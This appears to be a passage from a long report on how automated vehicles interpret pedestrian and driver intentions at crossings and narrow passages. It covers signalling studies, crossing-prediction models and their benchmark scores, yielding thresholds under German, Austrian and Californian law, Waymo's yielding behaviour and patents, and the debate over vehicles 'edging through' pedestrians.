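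Explicit signals are rare, and *That's a bit of a tight squeeze!* (Youssef, Waterson and Plant, 2025) examines when they occur. Nine people thought aloud while driving a route of about 12 kilometres through Southampton, then reviewed the video in an interview. The drives produced 175 encounters at narrow passages. Somebody flashed their headlights in 4.5 per cent of these, and somebody made a hand gesture in 3 per cent.

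What a signal meant depended on when the driver made it. Every flash or gesture made before the drivers had settled who would go came from the driver who then gave way. Most later signals were thanks. Drivers often used the early signals to remove doubt. One participant waited to see whether the other driver wanted to go, and went when that driver gestured. Another said they hadn't flashed because "it felt to me quite obvious what the situation was".

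The sample is small, with about a dozen signals from nine drivers and the people they met, and a researcher was in the passenger seat. But it suggests that drivers save explicit signals for when movement has failed to make things clear.

Formal expectations did not reliably predict who would go first. Where obstacles blocked only one side of the road, the participants expected the driver on that side to wait, but in 32 per cent of such encounters that driver went first. The participants also considered what the other driver was able to do. They looked for gaps an oncoming vehicle could pull into, and 91 per cent of vehicles without a suitable gap went through first. A machine could do much of this by measuring the lengths of gaps and vehicles.

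*Narrow passage interactions* (Youssef, Plant and Waterson, 2024) reports how 243 British drivers said they would interpret signals at a narrow passage. Flashed headlights meant "I am giving way" to 93 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for pulling in, 81 per cent for stopping, 74 per cent for a hand gesture and 48 per cent for slowing down without stopping.

The Highway Code tells drivers to flash their headlights only to let other road users know that they are there, but nearly all these drivers understand a flash to mean something else. A machine that followed the Code would miss that meaning, and one that followed custom would rely on a signal that the Code tells drivers not to send.

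Earlier German studies found similar interpretations of flashing and pulling in, which suggests that some of these customs cross borders. The survey recruited its drivers partly through driving forums, and a third held a professional licence, so it may overstate how uniform British habits are. The field observations described here all come from Europe and North America and provide little evidence about cities elsewhere.

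### Can a machine ignore gestures because they are rare?

Lee and colleagues were mainly interested in what signals automated vehicles should send, and they concluded that there may be limited need for explicit signals on faster urban roads. The counts only partly support the further conclusion that machines need not read gestures either.

A machine can miss some gestures without harm, because many are thanks, which require nothing from the person thanked. The interACT figures don't show how many, because the researchers combined the approach and the crossing, and put waves and raised hands in one category. The 38 gestures may therefore include thanks, waivers and requests to stop.

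The counts may also be too low, because observers miss subtle signals. After a trial, the interACT team dropped "clearly made eye contact" from its list because observers could not be sure of it. The team also avoided rush hours, when the details became too hard to follow. *Analysis of Implicit Communication of Motorists and Cyclists in Intersection* (2022) examines 206 encounters on video from a Braunschweig junction, but leaves out cases in which a cyclist waves a driver through, because the resolution was too low to show a wave.

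A wave too slight for researchers to see may still count in law, as the Styrian waiver case showed.

An average rate also doesn't show when people gesture. If drivers gesture mainly when they cannot otherwise agree, a machine that handles 95 per cent of encounters correctly without reading gestures may fail in the encounters where a gesture would have helped. At the interACT rate, a car that encountered a hundred pedestrians a day would see about five gestures, so a fleet would often face such encounters.

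How much it matters if a car misses a hand gesture depends on the duty. At a zebra crossing, a pedestrian who raises a hand to claim priority will usually also have walked up to the kerb and looked at the traffic, so a car that gives way in response to those actions rarely needs to recognise the gesture. Rasouli and colleagues also recorded pedestrians who gestured to a driver to go ahead although the driver had slowed or stopped. A car that ignored them would wait until they crossed or left.

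Missing a signal and misreading one are both worse in a narrow street. If a car misses a headlight flash, it may face another car that is also waiting, and neither will move. If it mistakes a flash of thanks for an invitation to go, it may drive into the path of the next vehicle.

An officer directing traffic can order a car to stop, turn or go back while standing in the same spot, so the officer's position does not show which order was given. A machine's training should therefore include officers' signals, even though drivers and pedestrians rarely gesture to each other.

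## How do machines predict whether someone will cross, and how well?

Pedestrians show what they will do mostly by moving, stopping and looking, and a camera on a car can record all three. Researchers have built many models to predict intentions from such recordings. On one widely used test, the best models are now right in 93 per cent of cases. That figure overstates how well machines read pedestrians, because the test contains many easy cases and nearly all the models forecast behaviour instead of recognising intentions.

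### From a camera image to a probability

Most published models detect and track the person, extract cues, combine them over a short clip, and output a probability that the person will cross. *TrajFusionNet+* (Landry and Akhloufi, 2026) describes a recent example.

A detector is a program that draws a rectangle around everything it classifies as a person and gives each rectangle a confidence score. Takken and You (2026), in *NightSteps*, used a popular detector called YOLOv8 on night-time video and discarded rectangles that scored below 0.35. A tracker then gives all the rectangles of one person the same number, so that later steps can follow that person from frame to frame. If the detector misses somebody, the later steps cannot predict whether that person will cross.

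TrajFusionNet+ uses 16 frames, just over half a second of video. It takes in the images, the car's speed, and the position and size of the rectangle around the pedestrian in each frame. A separate program marks which parts of an image are road, pavement, vehicles and people. From this the model gets the pedestrian's distance and angle to the nearest road and pavement, and to the two largest vehicles and two largest other pedestrians in view.

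Other models add the person's pose. PCPA, a 2021 model that researchers still use for comparison, gets the pose from a program that locates the body's joints. It gets the direction of the head from those joints and from a cropped picture of the person.

To combine the cues, TrajFusionNet+ extends the person's track two seconds into the future and draws the observed and predicted rectangles on the images. Transformers, networks that weigh the parts of a sequence against each other, then process the track, speeds, distances and images together. The output is the probability that the person will start to cross between one and two seconds after the clip ends, and someone still has to choose how high that probability must be for the car to stop.

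All this takes about 0.2 seconds on an ordinary graphics card, not counting detection and tracking. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels nearly three metres in that time. Landry and Akhloufi also removed parts of the model to see which mattered. The full model identified 88 per cent of the people who crossed in one dataset. It identified 85 per cent without the distances to road and vehicles, and only 76 per cent without the car's own speed.

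The car's speed helps predict crossing because people tend to cross in front of cars that have stopped or are slowing down. It is a cue about what the pedestrian can safely do, and only weak evidence of what the pedestrian wants.

### What people did and what they seemed to want

The two most popular datasets come from overlapping teams. *Are They Going to Cross?* (Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2017) introduced one of them, JAAD (Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving), which consists of the 346 mostly Ukrainian clips from the team's study of how pedestrians communicate. Researchers use two versions of JAAD. According to *TrajFusionNet* (2025), the smaller "behaviour" version consists largely of people who are crossing or about to cross. The full version adds 2,100 people who are away from the road and not crossing.

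Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019) published the second dataset, Pedestrian Intention Estimation (PIE). It contains over six hours of daytime, dry-weather driving footage from central Toronto, with 1,842 labelled pedestrians.

Both datasets record whether each person later crossed in front of the car. Anyone can check this label against the video, and most models train on it. PIE also has a label for whether the person seemed to want to cross. Asking people on the street was impractical, so the researchers had observers watch about three seconds of video, ending before the person crossed or the car arrived, and answer "Does this pedestrian want to cross the street?" on a five-point scale. Five people in a laboratory watched every clip, and online workers gave ten more answers per clip. More than 700 people took part.

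The participants agreed closely. On a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1, the laboratory group scored 0.97 and the online group 0.93. Only ten clips had an average answer of exactly "not sure". In these the pedestrian was, for example, close to the kerb or already on the road but busy with a phone or another person. Bus stops near crossings also confused people.

The second label fits a law about recognisable intention much better than the first, because the average answer of fifteen observers reasonably approximates what the attentive driver in the German and Austrian cases would have recognised.

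The observers' task does not exactly match a driver's legal duty. An arrow pointed out the pedestrian, and the video froze for four seconds at the start and again at the end, so the observers had an easier job than a driver. They also judged whether the person wanted to cross, not whether the car had to let them. In more than half of the test samples in which observers saw an intention to cross, the car had a green or yellow light. A judge applying the law may also settle a question that observers leave open, as the Vienna judge did for the man with the phone.

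JAAD has intention labels too, but Rasouli and Kotseruba (2024) chose not to use them in *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding*. JAAD's annotators had marked bystanders as not intending to cross and everyone else as intending to, without checking these labels against other observers' judgments.

### What the scores measure

PIE's own figures show how different the two labels are, and they also serve to explain the usual scores. Suppose someone treated the observers' answers as forecasts of who would cross in front of the car:

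| | Crossed in front of the car | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Observers thought the person wanted to cross | 512 | 898 |
| Observers thought the person did not | 2 | 430 |

(York University's *Pedestrian Intention Estimation (PIE) Dataset* page gives slightly different counts.)

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, which here is 512 plus 430 out of 1,842, or 51 per cent. A program that always answered "will not cross" would be right 72 per cent of the time, because most people in the dataset did not cross. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless it is compared with the score from always giving the same answer.

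Precision is the share of people flagged as crossing who did cross, here 512 out of 1,410, or 0.36. Recall is the share of those who crossed that the forecast caught, here 512 out of 514, or more than 0.99. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For the observers this gives 0.53. The program that always answers "will not cross" catches nobody, so researchers give it an F1 of zero.

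By these measures the observers predicted crossing poorly, but they judged whether people wanted to cross, which is what matters under the German and Austrian rules. They missed only two people who went on to cross. Most of their 898 "errors" were people who wanted to cross but had to wait for a light or a gap. A model that predicted crossing perfectly would class all 898 as not crossing, along with people waiting for a bus.

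A model is well calibrated if, when it gives a 40 per cent probability of crossing, people cross about 40 per cent of the time. Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors*, measured calibration by grouping forecasts of similar confidence and averaging the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size. Suppose a model makes 60 forecasts with 90 per cent confidence and gets 48 right, and 40 with 70 per cent confidence and gets 28 right. The first group has a gap of 10 points and the second has none, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10, or 0.06.

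Two models can have nearly the same F1 score and very different calibration. On the full version of JAAD, Gesnouin and colleagues found that one model had an F1 of 0.37 and a calibration error of 0.04, while another had an F1 of 0.35 and a calibration error of 0.19. A car that brakes when the predicted probability of crossing reaches a fixed threshold would behave much less predictably with the second model.

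### Scores from 2021 to 2026

Until 2021, researchers tested their models in different ways, which made the results hard to compare. *Benchmark for Evaluating Pedestrian Action Prediction* (Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos, 2021) set a common test procedure for JAAD and PIE and introduced PCPA, the best-performing model at the time. Landry and Akhloufi list PCPA's F1 as 0.78 on PIE and 0.57 on the full version of JAAD, compared with 0.87 and 0.73 for their own model. In five years, the models have clearly improved on the tests they were designed for.

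Several teams have tried vision-language models, which are general AI models that take in images or video together with text and answer in text. These models are attractive because they need little or no training on crossing clips. In *Seeing Beyond Frames*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro half-second clips from the behaviour version of JAAD and asked whether the marked pedestrian would be crossing one second later. They prompted the model to consider posture, movement, the car's motion and the surroundings, and to reply in one word.

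Gemini was right in 73 per cent of cases, which the researchers report as the best result on this test. When it predicted that someone would cross, it was right 96 per cent of the time (precision 0.96), but it missed about three in ten of the people who did cross (recall 0.69). Giving the model information about whether the car was speeding up or slowing down raised its accuracy from 64 to 73 per cent.

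Gemini's precision, recall and accuracy can only take these values together if about four-fifths of the people in the test crossed. A program that always answered "crossing" would therefore have been right about 80 per cent of the time, with an F1 of about 0.89 against Gemini's 0.80. Gemini's very high precision shows that it was not guessing and could tell clear cases apart, but it did not beat that program on this test. Several specialised models that Zambare and colleagues list did worse than Gemini.

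Azarmi, Rezaei and Wang (2025), in *Pedestrian Intention Prediction via Vision-Language Foundation Models*, put more work into the prompts. They started with a bare question and added, in turn, instructions about the person's posture, the car's speed and how that speed had changed. A second AI model reworded the prompts over 40 rounds, and the researchers kept the ones that scored best on 365 practice clips. Accuracy on those clips rose from 54 per cent with the bare question to 72 per cent with all the added instructions. Prompts with words such as "desire" and "tendency" did worse than prompts about posture and movement.

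With the best prompts, OpenAI's GPT-4V was 74 per cent accurate on JAAD, 81 per cent on PIE and 74 per cent on FU-PIP, a small dataset of busy junctions. On PIE, all seven specialised models were at least as accurate as GPT-4V, and the best reached 91 per cent, although Azarmi and colleagues conclude that vision-language models outperform specialised ones. On FU-PIP, GPT-4V led the best specialised model by one percentage point, which is about one pedestrian in 94 test samples.

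Both studies used models that their makers have since replaced. *NightSteps*, a November 2026 study by Takken and You, asked people, ChatGPT and Gemini to predict who would cross in night-time dashcam video collected from Amsterdam, Tokyo, Hong Kong, New York, Madrid and Buenos Aires. People were right in 88 per cent of cases (F1 score 0.80), ChatGPT in 79 per cent (0.64) and Gemini in 60 per cent (0.43). The human scores imply that at least 64 per cent of the pedestrians did not cross, so Gemini again did worse than it would have by always answering "will not cross".

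The human figure is a useful ceiling. Even attentive people trying to predict what pedestrians will do get about one case in eight wrong at night, partly because pedestrians change their minds and wait for reasons observers cannot see. A machine that scored 88 per cent on these clips would match them.

Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models*, tested whether models could predict from a pedestrian's own view if that person would cross or give way in the next second. The video was recorded in virtual reality while participants walked among automated shuttles. Always choosing the more common answer would have been right 57 per cent of the time. The best model not trained on such clips reached 63 per cent, and the best model trained on them reached 79 per cent. Adding the participant's eye movements and walking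 speed raised accuracy to about 83 per cent.

This shows that forecasting remains difficult even from the pedestrian's viewpoint, which a camera on the vehicle cannot capture. Li and colleagues also found that asking an untrained model to reason step by step lowered its accuracy and raised its answering time from 0.3 seconds to between two and four seconds, by which time the second it was supposed to predict had passed. In one example, the model wrongly inferred that a shuttle was still moving when it had stopped for the pedestrian.

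The table below compares these accuracies with the best score possible by giving the same answer every time. For JAAD, PIE and the night clips, the last column is approximate because it is calculated from the published counts or scores.

| Test | Who or what made the prediction | Accuracy | Best fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIE | PCPA (2021) | 86% | 72% |
| PIE | GPT-4V with tuned prompts | 81% | 72% |
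| PIE | TrajFusionNet+ (2026) | 93% | 72% |
| JAAD, full version | PCPA | 83% | 81% |
| JAAD, full version | TrajFusionNet+ | 89% | 81% |
| JAAD, behaviour version | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 80% |
| Night clips | Gemini | 60% | 64–76% |
| Night clips | ChatGPT | 79% | 64–76% |
| Night clips | People | 88% | 64–76% |
| First-person video | Best untrained model | 63% | 57% |
| First-person video | Best trained model, video only | 79% | 57% |

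### Models that estimate intention

All the systems in the table predict what pedestrians will do. Far fewer researchers have trained models on PIE's other label, which records whether observers thought a pedestrian wanted to cross and is the one that matters for a law about recognisable intention. The model that Rasouli and colleagues published with the dataset in 2019 agreed with the observers in 79 per cent of cases. A program that always answered "yes" would have come close to this, because the observers thought that 77 per cent of the pedestrians wanted to cross.

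Rasouli and Kotseruba tested four later models in 2024. They sorted the observers' answers into "wants to cross", "unsure" and "does not want to cross", and retrained each model to distinguish them. Accuracy ranged from 70 to 76 per cent, but always answering "wants to cross" would have scored 75 per cent. When they gave the three groups equal weight, the best model scored 45 per cent, compared with 33 per cent by chance.

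This is a weak result, whereas the observers agreed closely, so people can evidently read the signs. The test may understate what machines can do, because the researchers took models designed for forecasting and changed little except the training target. Models that relied more on pictures of the pedestrian told the groups apart better than models that relied on movement, which suggests that posture and head direction matter more for intention than for conduct.

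When Rasouli and Kotseruba trained one model on both tasks, it got both right in 63 per cent of samples and only one right in most of the rest. A company that wanted to show its cars recognise intentions would therefore have to test intention recognition separately.

### The car's own speed

Predictions of whether someone will cross are best when the car is stationary. Rasouli and Kotseruba measured average precision, which shows how reliably a model ranks people who will cross above people who won't, with 1 as a perfect score. On the PIE dataset, their best model scored 0.95 when the car was stationary, 0.73 at 10 to 20 kilometres an hour, and 0.16 above 30.

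Part of this drop comes from the measure itself, because a random ranking scores higher where more people cross. The person crossed in 79 per cent of the samples from a stationary car and in 4 per cent of those from a car moving faster than 30 kilometres an hour. The model was still much better than chance at the higher speed, but a score of 0.16 means many false alarms for every person it correctly flags.

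PIE also has many samples from a stationary car, including nearly two-thirds of the test samples in which somebody was about to cross. A stationary car has already done most of what the law requires, so a model's success on these samples is little evidence of whether a car relying on it would have slowed down in time.

A more serious problem is that the car's behaviour can make the forecast come true. Suppose a model has learned that people rarely step out in front of fast cars. When the car approaches a zebra crossing at speed, the model gives a low probability that a pedestrian there will cross, so the car drives on and the pedestrian stays on the pavement. The forecast was correct, but the car caused the outcome, and Austrian courts do not accept such a forecast as an excuse from human drivers.

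A model trained on the observers' judgements should be less prone to this, because people can want to cross whatever the car is doing. In the 2024 tests, the scores for estimating intention were poor for other reasons, but they hardly changed with the car's speed.

Another limitation is that most of the models predict crossings only one to two seconds ahead. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 14 to 28 metres in that time, but the driver in the Upper Austrian case should have begun to slow down when he was at least 40 metres from the schoolchildren.

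### New cities, unfamiliar behaviour

A model that does well on one dataset often does badly on another. Gesnouin and colleagues trained eleven models on PIE and tested them on JAAD, and vice versa. All of them did worse on the dataset they hadn't been trained on, and some did worse than random guessing weighted by how often people cross. The researchers did not consider any model's performance satisfactory.

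Four years later the problem is smaller but remains. Landry and Akhloufi trained each model on both datasets at once. The F1 of TrajFusionNet+ fell from 0.87 to 0.77 on PIE and from 0.73 to 0.65 on JAAD. Some of the drop came from leaving out the car's speed, which JAAD does not record in numbers. One 2022 model predicted that everyone in JAAD would cross and was right 20 per cent of the time, although it had scored 83 per cent when its makers trained it on JAAD alone.

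For *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* (2025), Bokkasam, Gangisetty and colleagues filmed more than 5,000 pedestrians in dense Indian traffic, often on streets without lights, crossings or pavements. They tested eight existing models. One of them, PCPA, had an F1 of 0.33, compared with 0.77 on PIE. A second measure, which depends less on how many people cross, is the chance that a model assigns a higher probability of crossing to a random person who crosses than to a random person who doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5, and PCPA fell from 0.86 on PIE to 0.71.

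Bokkasam and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to what they call rolling behaviour. Pedestrians hesitate, pause and change direction even after they have started to cross, because they don't expect drivers to give way. In one of their examples, a pedestrian hesitates, the car goes first, and the pedestrian doesn't cross. In a comparable clip from PIE, the car yields and the pedestrian crosses. What a hesitation means therefore depends on local driving habits, and a model trained on data from Toronto has learned the habits of drivers there.

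### People who are hard to read

Standing people are harder to predict than walking people, even in Toronto. In the 2024 tests, the best forecaster's average precision was 0.93 for walking people and 0.82 for standing people. The scores for estimating intention were 0.54 and 0.42 respectively. Observers also found standing people harder to judge, since 78 per cent of the samples they marked as unsure showed people who were mostly standing. The Austrian cases about waiting and waiver involve standing people too, and the difficulty of reading them is presumably why the cases reached court.

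A model's forecast can also change within a second or two. Rasouli and Kotseruba checked whether successive forecasts about the same person agreed. The best model on PIE was correct for 91 per cent of people when its scores were averaged over each person, but for only 80 per cent when every forecast about a person had to agree. A car that followed each forecast might brake, release the brake and brake again, which would confuse the pedestrian.

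The data fall short in darkness as much as the models do. By Takken and You's count, JAAD has three night clips and PIE has none. Their own clips begin to fill this gap, but include only footage in which pedestrians were clearly visible. The 88 per cent that people scored therefore doesn't measure how well they predict whether a pedestrian in dark clothes between two street lamps will cross.

Other researchers have also removed difficult cases. The 2019 study that introduced PIE left out 13 low-resolution or low-visibility videos when it tested on JAAD. According to Bokkasam and colleagues, the TITAN dataset leaves out the stretches in which something hides the pedestrian. PIE keeps and marks these stretches, but the main scores average over hidden and visible people, so they don't show how well a model predicts whether someone half hidden behind a parked van will cross.

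The same averaging hides errors about children and wheelchair users. If one person in a hundred in a test uses a wheelchair, a model could be wrong about every one of them and still score 99 per cent. None of the scores in this section is for either group alone. PIE labels people as "walking" or "standing", and a wheelchair user does neither. Wheelchair users also have no stride that a pose program could use to tell that they are setting off.

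The law gives these groups special attention. Section 26 of the German regulations names wheelchair users, and the Upper Austrian tribunal's instruction to assume that someone intends to cross applied above all to children. An overall accuracy of 93 per cent does not show that a car would meet either duty.

### The models in commercial vehicles

Companies that run driverless vehicles do not use these published models, which mostly work from a single forward-facing camera and a few hours of labelled video. The companies can use several kinds of sensor and recordings from their own fleets, so their models may well be much better, especially at night, when sensors that do not depend on daylight help to find people. Commercial and academic research overlap, though. Rasouli, for example, worked at Huawei's Canadian arm when he carried out the 2024 tests.

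Companies have disclosed some of their data. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has released a large set of recordings that researchers widely use to study how road users move. But Bokkasam and colleagues note that the recordings lack detailed labels of what pedestrians are doing, so they are hard to use for measuring how well anyone, including Waymo, reads an intention to cross. Recall notices occasionally include details about the software itself, such as a software change that led to trouble with school buses. They don't include the scores that researchers publish for JAAD and PIE, so outsiders have to judge the commercial models mainly by what the vehicles do on the road.

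## How should a vehicle act when the prediction is uncertain?

A driver at a zebra crossing meets the duty by letting the person cross. The driver's prediction matters only as an explanation afterwards. A car could always give way without any prediction software by stopping at every crossing, but it would break the law if it put the chance of someone crossing at 99 per cent and then drove on.

An automated vehicle needs a rule for turning the probability that a pedestrian wants to cross into an action. Even the best published models misjudge some pedestrians, so whoever writes the rule has to decide which mistakes the car should make more often. If the car stops at a lower probability, it will stop for more people who are only waiting for a friend but drive past fewer who want to cross.

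### Where to set the threshold

Suppose a model gives a probability *p* that the person at the kerb wants to cross. Stopping for someone who doesn't causes a loss *s*, mostly a few seconds' delay for the car and the traffic behind it. Driving past someone who does causes a loss *f*, which covers the offence, the fright and sometimes an injury. Correct decisions cause no loss.

If the car stops, it has made a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*s*. If it drives on, the expected cost is *pf*. Stopping is cheaper when

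(1 − *p*)*s* < *pf*

which rearranges to

*p* > *s* / (*s* + *f*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the car should stop when the probability is above 50 per cent. If failing to yield is 50 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2 per cent. Conversely, a threshold of 40 per cent implies that failing to yield is only one and a half times as bad as a needless stop, which few pedestrians would accept.

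Choosing *s* and *f* is difficult because no statute gives their ratio and it changes with the situation. A needless stop is worse with a lorry close behind, and a failure to yield is worse when the pedestrian is a child. The model also has to be well calibrated at low probabilities. If it gives people a 1 per cent chance of wanting to cross when 5 per cent of them do, the car will drive past many people it should have stopped for.

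The probability must also be the probability that a person wants to cross. If a model instead predicts what people will do, a 2 per cent threshold will not protect those who want to cross but are expected to wait for the car.

German and Austrian judges do not weigh these consequences once an intention is recognisable. The formula is for designers, who must write the car's instructions before anyone knows which pedestrians' intentions a judge would consider recognisable.

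### A thousand people at a crossing

Suppose 300 of 1,000 people standing at a zebra crossing want to cross, and a detector correctly classifies 90 per cent of those who do and 90 per cent of those who don't. It recognises 270 of the 300 and misses 30. Of the other 700, it correctly lets the car pass 630 and stops it needlessly for 70.

A court would ask of each of the 30 whether an attentive driver would have recognised that the person wanted to cross. For a few, the answer might be no, as it was for the Styrian woman who stood with her back to the traffic, and the car would have broken no rule. But when researchers showed people clips of pedestrians in Toronto, the observers mostly agreed about who wanted to cross, so an attentive driver would probably have recognised that most of the 30 did. Each failure to stop for one of those people is a separate breach, and stopping for the other 270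 is no defence.

The detector may still be better than human drivers. At the Munich zebra crossing in the interACT study, 14 per cent of vehicles passed the pedestrian, compared with 10 per cent for the detector. But courts compare a driver with an attentive driver, not an average one. A fleet also repeats its mistakes. If its cars met 1,000 such people a day, they would miss nearly 11,000 people a year who wanted to cross.

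A default rule that stops for anyone standing at the crossing does better on these figures, provided that failing to yield is 50 times as bad as a needless stop:

| Policy | People who wanted to cross and were passed | Needless stops | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the detector | 30 | 70 | 1,570*s* |
| Stop for everyone standing there | 0 | 700 | 700*s* |
| Never stop | 300 | 0 | 15,000*s* |

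The 2 per cent threshold gives the same answer. If the car followed the detector, it would drive past 660 people, of whom 30, or 4.5 per cent, want to cross. That is above the threshold, so the car should stop for all 660. Following the detector is better than the default rule only if a failure to yield is less than 21 times as bad as a needless stop, because it avoids 630 needless stops but causes 30 failures. At a ratio of 50, the detector would beat the default rule only if it missed no more than 12 of the 300 people who want to cross.

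Prediction software usually gives a probability for each person rather than a yes or no. A developer can therefore lower the probability at which the vehicle stops, so that it stops for more of the people it should but also makes more needless stops.

The default rule also ignores people who are still walking towards the crossing, whom Austrian law protects. In *How should automated vehicles (AVs) interpret the rules of the road?*, Ricci, Shergold and Parkhurst (2021) similarly asked whether, under proposed changes to Britain's Highway Code, somebody who approaches a junction clearly intending to cross is already "waiting to cross". If the default rule covers such people, the car must again judge who is only walking past, which the rule was meant to avoid.

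### Waymo's crossing policy

Waymo does not stop for everybody. Its blog post *Utilizing key point and pose estimation for the task of autonomous driving* (2022) gives the example of a person standing at a street corner, who may want the driver to wait, may be waiting for the driver to pass, or may be there for some other reason.

Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist in San Francisco, tested whether Waymo's cars would stop for him at a marked crosswalk. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, he took one step from the kerb into the crosswalk and stood still as a car approached. He tried this more than 20 times, and the cars stopped about three times in ten. The Washington Post published his column on 30 December 2024, and Ionescu (2024) summarised it the next day in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*.

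He could not work out why the cars sometimes stopped and sometimes didn't. Light traffic, a second pedestrian or one foot in the road did not reliably make them stop. Darting into the street did, but nobody should have to cross that way. Some cars passed him even when he was stuck on a small island halfway across.

Fowler's sample is small, just himself at one crosswalk, and he did not count how often human drivers stopped for him. Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk* notes that the speed limit there is 35 miles per hour and that many human drivers in Fowler's video also drove through.

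Waymo replied that its cars take into account "signals of pedestrian intent", including forward motion, as well as the speed and closeness of other vehicles. A car might also not stop if the cars beside it don't yield. The company did not admit to breaking any law but acknowledged that its cars could deal with pedestrians better.

Fowler objected that Californian law requires cars to stop for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, whatever the software predicts the pedestrian will do. He called Waymo's approach "classic Silicon Valley hubris". The wording of section 21950 mostly supports him, because it requires drivers to yield to someone "crossing the roadway" within the crosswalk, and Fowler was already in it. Waymo could argue that he was not crossing because he was standing still, but he was doing so because a car was coming, and Austria's highest administrative court rejected a similar argument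 from a driver in 1963. That ruling would not bind a Californian court, but the court would have to explain why a pedestrian should lose priority by checking that it is safe to go on.

Before a pedestrian steps off the pavement, and so before the Californian duty begins, a car can use a forecast to decide whether to slow down as a precaution or a courtesy. Once the pedestrian has stepped into the crosswalk, a forecast that they will wait is a poor reason to drive on.

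There is a safety argument for Waymo's point about neighbouring cars. If one car stops and the car in the next lane does not, the pedestrian may walk out from behind the stopped car into the other's path. But the statute makes no exception for this, and under the policy, whether the automated car yields depends on whether other drivers break the law. Phil Koopman, who researches automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, thought Waymo's cars should instead stop conspicuously to encourage other drivers to do the same.

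Waymo's patents describe in more detail a way to make these decisions. DRIVE's *Pedestrian Intent Yielding*, dated 19 November 2025, lists no owner, but its abstract is identical to that of Waymo's United States patent *Pedestrian intent yielding* (Mneimneh, Dorsey and Yan, 2024). Waymo applied for the patent in July 2022, more than two years before Fowler's column.

The patented method estimates how likely a person is to intend to cross. A model then combines this estimate with information about the person and the car to score how likely it is that the car should yield because of that intention. Nobody has to write down *s* and *f*, but whoever selects the examples of yielding used to train the model makes much the same choice.

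*Pedestrian Crossing Intent Yielding* (2023), a related patent application, describes a system that gives each pedestrian two scores, one for the likelihood that they intend to cross and one for the likelihood that they will. A person can score high on intention and low on action, for example because they expect the traffic not to let them through. In that case, the system predicts that the person will yield. Trea's *Khaled Refaat*, a database entry for one of Waymo's inventors, lists Waymo as the patent's owner and July 2025 as the grant date.

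The application allows the car either to continue past such a person or to brake if it determines that a courteous driver would probably yield. At a German or Austrian zebra crossing, the law requires the car to brake. The application also covers other parts of the road, where driving on is often lawful in those countries.

Patents describe what a company might build, so they don't prove that the cars Fowler met used this system. But his results are consistent with it, because a man who steps off the kerb and then stands still looks like someone who wants to cross but will wait.

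The application also describes how people label the training examples. A labeller can mark the intention to cross as true if somebody does not cross at once but does cross at the first safe opportunity. This is better than recording only whether the person crossed immediately, but it could still mislabel a pedestrian who wanted to cross and gave up after too many cars had driven past.

Each score has its own threshold, which authorised administrators can adjust. The company therefore chooses the thresholds, but it doesn't bear all the harm from a failure to yield. Fowler pointed out that a human driver who fails to yield risks a ticket, whereas in California at that time a computer driver could not get a meaningful one. A company that counted only its own losses would choose a smaller *f* and a higher threshold than a pedestrian would.

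### The case against always yielding

A cautious car can inconvenience other people. Brad Templeton, who used to take guests for rides in Google's early automated cars, gives an example in *On crosswalks and safety driver interventions for robocars*, a 2018 post on his blog, 4brad. Google had put a parking sign, roughly the height of a person, at the entrance to a crosswalk. The car's laser sensor could not tell the sign from a pedestrian, so the car stopped. A person waiting there would eventually have left, but the sign would not, so the human safety driver had to take over.

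Templeton accepts that drivers should slow down for somebody standing at a marked crosswalk. He objects to slowing for everyone beside the road, which would make traffic much slower for little benefit. Most of this criticism doesn't apply to the default rule in the table, because that rule applies only at crossings.

Large crowds are a harder problem. One Slashdot reader described a Waymo that waited at least five minutes at a junction while people streamed across to a car park, with five or six cars stuck there. Other readers replied that a law-abiding human driver would have waited just as long, and that the junction needed a traffic light or an officer. They were right about the law, but with a crowd like this *s* can be minutes instead of a few seconds.

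Stopping can also cause collisions. In August 2026, another vehicle rear-ended a Waymo in Denver that, according to Waymo, was yielding to a pedestrian (Metzger, 2026, *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*). The police cited the human driver for following too closely. Although the driver behind is thus legally to blame, a designer should still include the risk of such collisions in *s*. This risk matters most on fast roads, where braking early and gently reduces it.

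The most contested objection to a car that always stops is that people will exploit it. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission raised this in a joint consultation that began in 2018. They noted that pedestrians had stepped in front of automated vehicles in many trials, and that a vehicle could have trouble leaving a car park if people did not let it through. They then asked whether it would ever be acceptable to program a vehicle to "edge through" pedestrians, so that someone who didn't move faced some chance of injury.

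Of the 125 who responded to this question, around 60 were strongly against, and around 30 argued in favour, mostly with conditions. Charles Fox, who studies the game theory of such encounters, made the strongest case in favour. According to the Scottish Law Commission's analysis of the responses, he argued that if a vehicle is completely safe, other road users will learn this and take priority every time, so the vehicle will make no progress. He concluded that it must be able to make a "credible threat" of hitting them or penalising them in some other way, even if it almost never carries out the threat.

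Fox's logic is sound for a pedestrian who cares only about crossing first and knows that the car will stop. It applies mainly to stationary or crawling vehicles, because a faster car is a threat however its makers program it. At 50 kilometres an hour, even hard braking on a dry road takes about 12 metres, so the car will probably hit a pedestrian who steps out closer than that. Even for slow or stationary vehicles, Fox's wording allows for penalties other than injury. Apollo Vehicle Safety, a consultee, suggested increasingly loud warnings or spraying water, and distinguished between edging forward to encourage people to move and deliberately touching them.

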